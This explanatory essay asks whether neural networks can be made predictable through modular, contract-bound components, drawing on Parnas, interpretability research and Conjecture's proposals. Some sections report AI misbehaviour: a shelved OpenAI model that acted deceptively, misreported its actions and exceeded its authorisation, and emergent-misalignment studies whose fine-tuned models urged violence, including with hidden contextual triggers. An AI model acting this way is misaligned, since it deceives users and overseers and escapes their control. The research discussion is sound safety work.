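# Whether neural networks can be made as predictable as engineered software: the case for modular, composable components

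## What predictability means for software and for trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and let a computer adjust them step by step until the function does well on a large collection of examples. Neural networks can now translate, write programs and hold conversations, but their makers can seldom predict what they will do in untested situations. Programmers can often make such predictions about ordinary software, largely because it consists of parts whose behaviour they already know. Some researchers hope to give neural networks similar parts, either by training the networks differently or by decomposing networks that are already trained.

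### Inside a network

The simplest building block is a layer. It takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds another list of weights $b$, and passes each result through a simple curve or threshold $\sigma$:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

The numbers in $h$ are activations, each the output of a neuron. Unlike weights, they change from one input to the next. Stacking layers lets the network compute things that no single layer could.

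Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that list:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_l$ comes from a small network of the plain kind described above. The running total $x_l$ is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back to it, so all the layers share a single channel. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token and runs through 94 layers, as Costa and Vicente (2026) note in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks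 one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Training needs a loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. Gradient descent works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest and makes that change, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

One training step can change every weight in the network. After the main training, developers usually fine-tune the network, which means continuing the same procedure on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

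A feature is a property of the input that a trained network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The direction is a fixed list of numbers $v$ whose dot product $v \cdot x$ with the activations $x$ is large when the property is present. Networks appear to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. Ablation means removing a part, or fixing its output at a constant, to see what depends on it.

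### Code that people write and weights that training finds

A small program can decide whether a year is a leap year with one line of logic. It returns yes if the year is divisible by 4, unless the year is also divisible by 100 and not by 400. Anyone who reads that line can tell that the program will return no for 2100, even if nobody has ever run it on 2100.

A network can be trained on the same question, with every year from 1901 to 2099 as an example. Every fourth year in that range is a leap year, because 2000 is divisible by 400. The examples therefore fit both the true rule and the cruder rule "every fourth year", along with any number of stranger rules that give the same answers through 2099 but different ones afterwards. Gradient descent will settle on one of these rules without anyone choosing which. The weights are a table of decimals with no line about centuries, so one has to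 run the network to learn what it does with 2100. A programmer who had seen only those years might also write the cruder rule, but a colleague could find the mistake in the source code.

People disagree about how much this difference should change the way we think about AI. In *Technologies and Terminology*, David Manheim argues that software is the wrong category for it. Readers had objected when he made the claim more bluntly in an earlier essay. One commenter, gjm, replied that AI does count as software, but only "in something like the same way a human being is chemistry", and Manheim accepted the correction. Human bodies run on chemistry, but chemistry is rarely useful for explaining why somebody changed jobs. Similarly, the code that multiplies a model's matrices is short and legible, but it explains almost nothing about why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Manheim expects deep learning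 to need its own concepts, much as programming needed ideas that circuit design had not supplied, and he suggests the name "deepware".

He writes that every large software project has some people who understand at least large sections of it, because otherwise they could not have built it. A trained network can work even though nobody understands any section of it.

Large programs do surprise their makers, and often. The authors of a weather-forecasting program cannot tell tomorrow's forecast without running it, though every line is ordinary code. gjm mentioned the monstrous Excel spreadsheet, which nobody debugs in the way they would debug a normal program. Another commenter under Manheim's post described faults that might sit in the application, a library, a driver, the firmware or the silicon, and that feel inscrutable for as long as the hunt lasts. So it would be wrong to set a perfectly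 transparent kind of machine against a perfectly opaque one. It helps more to ask what exactly somebody can foresee, and people mean at least four different things by calling a system predictable. The leap-year program has all four:

- The same input gives the same output. Run the program on 2100 a thousand times and it returns "no" a thousand times.
- One can foresee its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Reading the rule settles the year 2400.
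- One can foresee the effect of a change. Delete the exception for centuries and the result flips for 1900, 2100 and other such years, and for no others.
- One can foresee the behaviour of a whole from its parts. Somebody who writes a calendar that counts the days between two dates can rely on the leap-year program without reading it.

Trained networks fare very differently on the four.

### The same input, the same output

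Chatbots give different answers to the same question, mostly because the software deliberately draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers still vary.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. The same matrix multiplication on the same data, run a thousand times on a graphics chip, gives the same result to the last bit. The differences in language models' outputs are therefore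 mostly not due to the cause many engineers had supposed, which was that graphics chips work on many pieces of a sum at once and the pieces finish in an unpredictable order.

The order of additions also varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines split up sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so when a user sends the same question twice, the computed values can differ in the last decimals. Occasionally this changes which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the texts diverge from that point.

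Thinking Machines asked the Qwen3-235B model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote three operations (a normalisation step, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

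So engineers can make a network's output repeatable, with an overhead that will probably shrink. The episode also shows that hand-written software can surprise the people who work with it, and that such surprises tend to end with an identifiable cause and a repair, in this case in three places in the code. But the repair did not make the network's learned behaviour easier to foresee. Reading a thousand identical paragraphs about Feynman doesn't help anyone predict what the model will write about the next physicist.

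### New inputs

Since nobody can read the rule a network follows, developers test the model on questions that were not in its training and assume it will perform similarly on similar questions. This gives them statistical knowledge of its behavior, but only after the model exists.

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital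 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also improved at complex tasks and at finishing what it started.

Tests showed OpenAI that the model's behavior had worsened, but the press accounts give no rates, so the size of the regression is unclear. OpenAI now plans to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends. Software firms also cancel releases when tests go badly, but their engineers can compare the old source code with the new and read what changed. Comparing two sets of weights gives only a very long list of numerical differences, with no explanation of any of them.

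### The effect of a change

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this problem as "changing anything changes everything." Their systems were far simpler than today's language models, but both are trained by fitting all the weights jointly. If one input signal changes in character and engineers retrain the model, the weights on all the other signals may change too.

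Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much stranger example ten years later, in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security hole (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model wrote bad code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

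They also ran two controls, which Giordani (2025) summarizes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for teaching purposes. The second control is more informative because the model learned to produce the same text and only the apparent purpose differed.

Costa and Vicente repeated the comparison with four models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers better aligned with what people would want from an assistant.

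| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The drop in the last column is the well-known result, but Qwen3 also fell eleven points in the middle column, after fine-tuning on secure code, the harmless control. Costa and Vicente also had the models fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Secure Python has no obvious bearing on a moral questionnaire, so the shift it produced is the kind of side effect Sculley's slogan would lead one to expect.

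The effect also does not carry over reliably from one model to another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible outcome. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. On the original study's eight questions, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models, although it did make their answers more discriminatory. These results call for some caution because the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, their light fine-tuning method reached only some of the weights in Qwen3.8-27B, and measured rates in this field depend heavily on the questions and the grading model. Even so, an engineer who relied only on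 the GPT-4o results would have mispredicted how most of these models behaved.

The effects of repairs have proved as hard to predict as the damage. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, and the resulting models looked fine on the standard questions. But the misaligned answers came back when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the insecure-code training. Mixing the good data with the bad from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave less than 0.4% misaligned answers on the plain questions but 22.3% with the code-like prompt.

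In another experiment, which involved no code, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even the original control with the teaching requests looks weaker now, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data is misaligned when the question resembles the training requests. Tests can therefore miss misalignment if they leave out the contexts that trigger it, as a test of the recipe model that mentioned only road trips would have.

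Emergent misalignment now seems less mysterious than it first did. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations on each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations on the prompts in a harmful dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on that dataset. The closer a test prompt had been to the training data, the more malicious the answers to it tended to become, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

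This is a prediction about the effect of a change, and it is evidence against the view that the behaviour of networks is unknowable in principle, but it is quite limited. The correlation holds between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result, though many other layers did nearly as well. More importantly, the distance depends only on the prompts. A dataset of good medical advice in reply to the same questions would give exactly the same distances and, presumably, no misalignment. The method of Li and colleagues can therefore predict which questions a harmful fine-tune will affect most, but not whether a given fine-tune will be harmful.

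Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the model. Giordani holds that training on insecure code erodes the good behaviour instilled by earlier fine-tuning, so older behaviour resurfaces. Wang and colleagues found the effect just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion of that training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They point instead to a feature they call a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed the misalignment. A result from Li and colleagues casts doubt on whether engineers could use such a direction as a reliable control. They used a different method to extract a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code. When they ablated it in a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice,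 misalignment increased.

### The whole from its parts

The leap-year program is useful to someone making a calendar because it comes with what programmers call a contract, a statement of what it will output that others can rely on without looking inside. The trouble with batch sizes came from a contract that was too weak. Each arithmetic routine guaranteed the same result for the same numbers in the same batch, but the server as a whole still gave varying answers because the contract didn't specify the batch size, which kept changing. Once the engineers had strengthened the contract to "the same result in a batch of any size", the repeatability of the whole followed from that of the parts, and the 1,000 identical completions confirmed it.

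Those routines are hand-written, however. The nearest thing to a parts list for what the network has learned is a catalogue of features. Wang and colleagues had a catalogue of 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o, from which they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Even if every feature had an accurate description, forecasting the model's answer to a new question would also require knowing how the active features combine in all the later layers, which the separate descriptions do not include.

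Two readers of Manheim reached opposite conclusions about whether anyone can close this gap. One recalled a 2012 conference talk about networks whose individual neurons would compute interpretable functions. The approach had struck this reader as hopeless, because a large enough collection of interpretable neurons would be as opaque as any other network, and so would any representation, however logical, once it had absorbed the complexity of the world. The other reader compared today's models with early electronics, when vacuum tubes failed constantly, and with early software, which wasn't divided into separate parts. Engineers solved both problems, in software partly by separating systems into layers that they could debug one at a time. This reader thought something similar might be possible for networks, but Manheim was sceptical.

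Neither reader offered an experiment, but the comparison with electronics has an obvious weakness. People designed the layers in software and kept to them, whereas nothing in the gradient descent rule given above prevents a weight on one side of a boundary from coming to depend on a weight on the other.

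## The argument for composable components, premise by premise

Programmers have to decide how to divide a program into parts, and if they divide it poorly they can lose most of the benefit of having parts. David Parnas showed this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), using a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. The program takes a list of lines, such as film titles, and forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For *Sleeping Beauty* and *Black Swan* it prints "Beauty Sleeping", "Black Swan", "Sleeping Beauty" and "Swan Black", so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

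### Modules, interfaces and contracts

Most programmers would divide this program by steps. One part reads the lines, another makes the shifts, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. The parts share tables in memory that pack four characters into each machine word, and the programmer of each part has to know that format.

In Parnas's alternative, a single part, called line storage, manages the stored text. Every other part gets characters by calling CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. In the example, CHAR(1, 2, 1) is "B", the first letter of "Beauty". Only the code of line storage depends on how the characters are packed. Parnas called this principle information hiding, because each part hides one design decision from all the others. He then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse, and worked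 out which parts would need rewriting.

| Decision to reverse | Division by steps | Division by information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every part | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | Every part | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shifter, sorter and output | Shifter |
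| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorter and output | Sorter |

Line storage is a module in the sense that matters for neural networks because it does one identifiable job and affects the rest of the system only through a known interface. An interface is the set of signals through which a part receives its input and passes on its output. CHAR takes three numbers, r, w and c, and returns one character. Its contract is that it returns the right character if line r exists and word w of that line has at least c characters. The sorter's author can rely on this without reading the storage code, and a colleague can rewrite the storage code without breaking the sorter, as long as the contract still holds.

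Components are composable when people can work out their joint behaviour from their contracts and the way they are connected. Suppose one component $f$ turns any input in a set $A$ into an output in a set $B$, and another component $g$ turns any input in a set $B'$ into an output in a set $C$. If everything in $B$ also lies in $B'$, then

$$x \in A \;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x)) \in C$$

An engineer can draw this conclusion without looking inside either component, and can repeat the step for any number of more components. The engineer must still check that $g$ accepts everything $f$ can produce.

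A contract can also specify too much. Parnas specified the order in which his shifter delivered the shifts, and he later considered this a design error. The fixed order ruled out a version that produced the shifts alphabetically from the start and so needed no separate sorting.

He also noted that the two divisions could produce exactly the same machine code, which complicates any comparison with neural networks. The modules exist in the text that people read and edit, but their boundaries may disappear from the version that runs. A network's weights are a running version with no such text behind them. A modular description of the network might therefore exist even though the weights have no visible boundaries, but somebody would have to construct it.

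### The four premises

The case for building or finding such parts in neural networks rests on four premises:

1. Software is predictable largely because it is made of components with contracts.
2. A network's computation can be divided into components with contracts.
3. The contracts still hold when components are combined.
4. The cost in capability and effort is bearable.

If all four premises are true, developers could predict what a network will do in untested situations and set bounds on what it can do. They would not know from this that its goals are good. Parnas's program, for example, would index a library or a blacklist equally reliably. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the London AI company Conjecture, makes this distinction explicitly. It aims at "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that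 can do most of what people can do with their minds. Conjecture adds that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster with such a system.

Premise 3 still needs support, because the derivation above assumed that $f$ and $g$ interact only at the interface. Researchers could understand every part of a network separately and still fail to predict how the whole behaves, and some argue that interpretability does not compose.

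If premise 4 is false, the project could fail even if the other three hold. The premise came up in 2020 in a discussion under Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, which proposes that developers should understand a network's mechanism well enough to tell, before they release it, whether it could be catastrophic. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared the cost of training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the cost of understanding one. Training cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. Shah called this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper, because the pioneers of any method pay more than their successors, but he agreed that even a hundredfold cost would probably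 be too much. Shah also worried about how the work of understanding networks would grow with their size. In the best case, where networks are neatly modular, it grows in proportion to size. He thought it more likely to grow faster, because people may fail to recognise the modules even when they exist.

Programmers can keep modules separate without slowing the program down, an advantage that network designers may lack. Parnas's second division would run more slowly than the first if every call to CHAR were a separate jump between modules, but he noted that a suitable tool could merge the modules when it assembled the program.

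### How much of software's reliability comes from its modules

Parnas himself provides the first evidence against premise 1. By 1972 programmers already had techniques for writing and replacing modules separately, yet the systems people most often cited as problem systems were "highly modularized programs".

A more recent case is the Oracle Database, which large companies use to store their records. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour of Conjecture retell a former Oracle employee's account from an internet forum. The code runs to millions of lines, and its behaviour depends on thousands of settings that affect one another in undocumented ways. After changing a single line, a developer runs millions of tests, which takes days. Thousands of them fail, and the developer adjusts settings until they pass. Leahy and Alfour tell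 this as a horror story about what happens when nobody understands a program. But if the account is true, it also suggests that a company can keep a badly understood program usable by testing it enough, since Oracle sells the database and its customers rely on it. SQLite, a much smaller database that runs inside most phones, has a far better reputation for its code, but its developers still maintain about 590 lines of tests for every line of the program.

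So testing deserves a large share of the credit. It is hard to say how large, because most of the other methods that make software reliable work on modules and their contracts:

- A unit test compares the output of one module with its contract. Leahy and Alfour point out that even Oracle's developers can test small pieces of code in isolation, which nobody can do with an undivided network.
- A type is a label for the kind of value that a function accepts or returns, such as a date or a whole number. The compiler checks that the labels match before the program ever runs, so a type is in effect a small contract with automatic enforcement.
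- A formal proof needs a precise statement to prove, and proofs about large programs usually proceed part by part, with the contract of one part serving as an assumption in the proof of the next.

Long use is the exception, since a program that has run for twenty years has lost many of its bugs however tangled it is. A network could in principle earn trust in the same way, but it would lose more of that trust when updated. If an engineer replaces one software module behind an unchanged interface, the program's history still provides most of the evidence it did about the other modules. Retraining can change any part of a network, so the old version's record is much weaker evidence about the new one. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests.

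Premise 1 therefore seems true in a weaker form than its advocates sometimes suggest. Contracts reduce the effort the other methods take and let their results carry over from one version to the next, but they don't replace those methods.

Another objection is that contracts in real software are never complete. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when a detail it omits affects the result anyway. The arithmetic routines that gave different sums for different batch sizes were leaky. In the discussion with Filan, Shah said that all abstractions leak, and that when people stack many of them to understand a network, the errors could hide the problem they are looking for. He added that bugs are common even in programs whose authors wrote every line and presumably understood it.

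Shah's main illustration was a laptop, whose mechanisms he did not understand despite long training in computer science, even though engineers design laptops to be intelligible and teachers have worked hard to explain them. He would be "shocked" if anybody could trace how a laptop loads a website down to the individual gates, the tiny switches on its chips. Filan replied that nobody needs to, as long as the manufacturer's staff understand the intermediate subsystems and how these combine. They can treat faults in the gates as a small random error rate, and he added that no single person has to understand all the subsystems. Shah accepted this and withdrew the example, which he had meant only to illustrate difficulty.

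The laptop is rather good evidence for premise 1. No one holds the whole machine in their head, yet people can predict what it does because each team relies on the contracts of the others. It is less reassuring about networks because, as another participant observed, engineers built laptops up over years from parts they already understood. Shah argued that developers who train a whole network at once and only then try to decipher it are like people who find a laptop before anybody has made one. Building and understanding small modules first avoids that problem but gives up much of the performance that comes from training everything together. He also mentioned a mixed approach, in which developers train a moderately capable network as a whole, study its modules, and use them when training a more capable one.

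Filan also suggested a way to deal with the leaks. Once people have a description of a module that would make the system safe if it were accurate, they can train the module further to fit the description better. He hoped the remaining errors in separately retrained modules would be unrelated to one another and would lead to poor performance instead of catastrophe. Shah asked why one wouldn't just run the description instead of the module. He guessed that this would work badly, because the leaks probably mean that no watertight abstractions exist. Neither of them had experimental evidence to settle the question.

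### Contracts where nobody can define the right answer

The contract for CHAR is easy to write because everyone agrees which letter comes first in "Beauty". Developers tend to use neural networks for tasks where the correct output is hard to specify. Leahy and Alfour describe what people want from AI as anything one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but cannot yet formalise as ordinary code. If nobody can state the correct output, it is unclear what a contract for such a component could contain.

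Kästner, Kang and Apel, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, regard this lack of specifications as one of the key differences between machine learning and traditional software engineering. Their example is a system that captions photographs using three models. A detector predicts which of 1,000 common objects are in the picture, a language model turns those objects into 500 plausible sentences, and a ranker picks the best one. The system captioned a photograph of a cake made of nappies at a baby shower "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector reported a blender with low confidence, the language model treated a sitting blender as plausible, and the ranker chose the sentence despite the low confidence score. Because none of the models had a specification, an engineer could not say which one was at fault.

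A specification classifies each output as right or wrong, but developers judge a model by its accuracy over many examples, and accuracy figures do not compose well. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time and the second works on the output of the first. If their errors are independent and both must be right, the pair is right about 90% of the time, and a chain of eighteen such models would be right about 40% of the time. (Baidu's self-driving system contains eighteen models, though they need not form one chain.) These figures also assume that the second model stays 95% accurate on the first model's outputs. Developers measured that accuracy on the second model's own test examples, which may look quite different, and nobody has checked that $B$ lies inside $B'$ in the notation used above.

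Ordinary software has a milder version of the same problem. Telephone engineers once developed call forwarding and call waiting separately, and the two services conflicted when a call reached a busy line. Kästner and colleagues also describe a house with automatic heating, a ceiling fan and a component that opens the windows. Even if each has a good contract, the fan may still blow the heated air out of the window. The components affect each other through the air, which is not part of any interface. The residual stream shared by a transformer's layers might cause similar problems.

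One reply to the objection is that prediction doesn't require a standard of correctness. Anybody who knows that a thermometer always reads two degrees too high can still rely on it. Likewise, a contract for a learned component only has to describe what the component will output, whether or not people would want that output. This seems right, but the contract still needs a suitable vocabulary. A description in terms of pixels would be accurate but far too long to use, while a short one in terms of pedestrians requires somebody to decide whether a statue or a person inside a cardboard box counts as a pedestrian.

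A second reply is that partial contracts may be enough. They can limit the range of an output, require that something stay constant (a translation program should not alter the figures in an invoice), or forbid certain outputs altogether. Kästner and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars, in which cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each suggest a different speed. The designers can make the car adopt the lowest suggestion:

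$$v = \min(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n)$$

The car's target speed will then never exceed any of the suggestions, no matter how the components arrived at them. Android phones similarly block an app from making calls without permission. In both cases a few hand-written lines provide the guarantee, and the learned parts need no contract. Kästner and colleagues conclude that decomposition without perfect modularity is acceptable as long as engineers expect interactions and plan for them. They note that most home-automation components work well together most of the time.

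Partial contracts work much better for speeds and permissions than for conversation. When GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, recommended violence as a way to make money, its answer was grammatical English of normal length and would have met any limit on range or format. To forbid it, a designer would need a definition of harmful advice, which nobody can write. Developers can train a second network to recognise harmful advice, but this gives them a measured accuracy rather than a guarantee. The specification objection therefore allows useful bounds on what a system can do in the world, but it remains a serious obstacle to contracts about the meaning of what the system writes.

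### Who wants composable networks, and what for

Advocates of composable components disagree about where the components should come from. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), wants to find them in existing networks. He compares a network's weights to a compiled binary, which is a program translated into machine instructions. He compares the architecture to the processor that runs the program, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

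The comparison with software supports the argument that understanding a network is feasible. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so testing can't cover them all. The same is true of large programs, but reverse engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of behaviour on all inputs. A network's weights are also such a description, though Olah expects reverse-engineering them to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

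He considers meaningful variables more important than modularity. He writes that a program made of one giant function would be difficult to understand, but a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be terrifying. In his view, researchers should first find the features, and modules may then make the job easier. He even suggests that features would provide the ultimate modularity, since each weight could be understood by itself as a connection between two features.

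The analogy's weak point is that a trained network never had a readable version. A binary usually did, because someone first wrote the program in a readable language, with variables and modules, so the reverse engineer is looking for something that once existed. It might still be possible to write a readable version of a network, but reverse engineers' success with ordinary binaries is limited evidence that it is.

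Conjecture wanted to build systems out of understandable parts from the start. Its 2023 proposal used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why. It said developers should use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is, much as Rust programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" when the usual guarantees about memory do not apply. The finished system would solve problems the way people do, and it should be able to replace a human worker without drastically changing how the surrounding organisation behaves. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it feared helping competitors build more powerful AI, so outsiders could not judge whether the plan would work. Conjecture conceded that its approach would be a slower path to AGI.

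By December 2024 the plan had become more concrete and rather different in emphasis. Leahy and Alfour presented a five-phase roadmap ending in cognitive emulation. The early phases concern tools for "cognitive software", meaning short programs that call a language model for the steps ordinary code can't do. Conjecture had built a platform for running such programs and a prototype programming language. One inspiration was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small pieces of code and reusing them in later ones. People can read the code to inspect what the system has learned, but its quality degrades over time. Alongside sensible skills such as "craftChest", Voyager wrote "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which are too specific to be much use elsewhere.

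In this design the modules lie outside the network. The roadmap's example of a program is a single line that asks a language model for "a random fluffy mammal". The code around that line may be clear, but nothing in it guarantees that the answer will be a mammal. Leahy and Alfour eventually want to change the model itself. They imagine an "empty" language model, trained on patterns without facts, to which developers would add facts one at a time while checking how the model generalises from each. They considered it too expensive to build and were working on fine-tuning instead, in research they called highly speculative.

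Constructability, a proposal from 2024, goes further and would replace networks with plain code wherever possible. Language models would write the code, and people and other programs would review every change before accepting it. Its proponents point to the chess program Stockfish, which gained about 780 points on the Elo rating scale between its first and tenth versions while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. Stockfish used no neural network in those years, but its developers added one in 2020 because it made the program stronger. The example therefore also shows the limits of plain code.

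The proponents tested the idea on a class of flower photographs, mostly daisies. They trained tiny networks to recognise petals and the central disk, then combined these into a detector for flower heads and then for whole flowers. The combined detector was right on 76% of test pictures, half of which showed the flower, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network. They used Segment Anything, a large neural network from Meta, to cut the pictures into segments and then sorted the segments by hand, so the prototype fell short of being plain code. Legible code can also be dangerous if its author is untrustworthy. Programmers hold contests in which they hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and a capable AI could presumably do the same.

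Hridesh Rajan's laboratory has a more practical purpose, described in *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026). Its researchers divide trained networks into modules, such as one for each class an image classifier can recognise, so that engineers can reuse a part in another network, replace it, or repair a fault without retraining everything. They hope to save money and energy and to make AI more dependable. A module may be reusable as long as it still works in another network, even if nobody can interpret what is inside. Olah's aim is almost the reverse, since he could fully explain a network even if no part could be removed without damaging the rest.

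## What evidence would count for or against composable components

Olah wants to explain a network's parts and Rajan wants to reuse them, so they would look for different evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding broadly enough to cover both aims. Under its definition, people understand how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network or designing a better one.

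### Four tests

This definition suggests four tests for components. The tests bear directly on premise 2, that a network divides into components with contracts, and premise 3, that those contracts still hold when the components are combined.

| Test | What researchers do and measure | Supports the aim | Counts against it | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Describe the components, write down forecasts for a new kind of input, run the network and count the correct forecasts | Forecasts beat those of someone who knows only the network's past behaviour | Forecasts do no better, or fail once the inputs change | 2 |
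| Edit | Change one component and measure the effect on the intended behaviour and on all others | Only the intended behaviour changes | Other behaviours change about as much | 2 |
| Exchange | Swap a component for another with the same contract, or move it to another network, and measure the loss in performance | Almost no loss, with the rest of the system untouched | The system fails until engineers retrain the rest | 2 and 3 |
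| Combination | Forecast from their contracts what several components will do together, and measure the error | The error stays small as components are added | The error grows, or unforeseen behaviour appears | 3 |

The prediction test comes closest to what people want from engineered software. Interpretability researchers want the same from networks, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) states that detecting failures on unfamiliar data is still a significant challenge for current methods.

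The edit test is easier to run, since researchers can break a component and see what else breaks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each task, they identified the 10% of parts that mattered most on each of 1,000 examples. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half of the examples, then set the outputs of those parts to zero.

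Li and Subramani first took large parts: attention heads and the entire feedforward network in each layer. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the same number of random parts, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The difference between the task's own circuit and another task's was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. With single neurons as the parts, the damage was far more specific to the task, but typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a given example belonged to the circuit shared across examples. A module has to be both stable and separate, and Li and Subramani found no parts at either level that were both.

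Engineers can run the exchange test without understanding what is inside a component, as with Parnas's line storage module. If they have to retrain the neighbouring layers before a new component works, the old one was affecting those layers in some way that its contract didn't specify.

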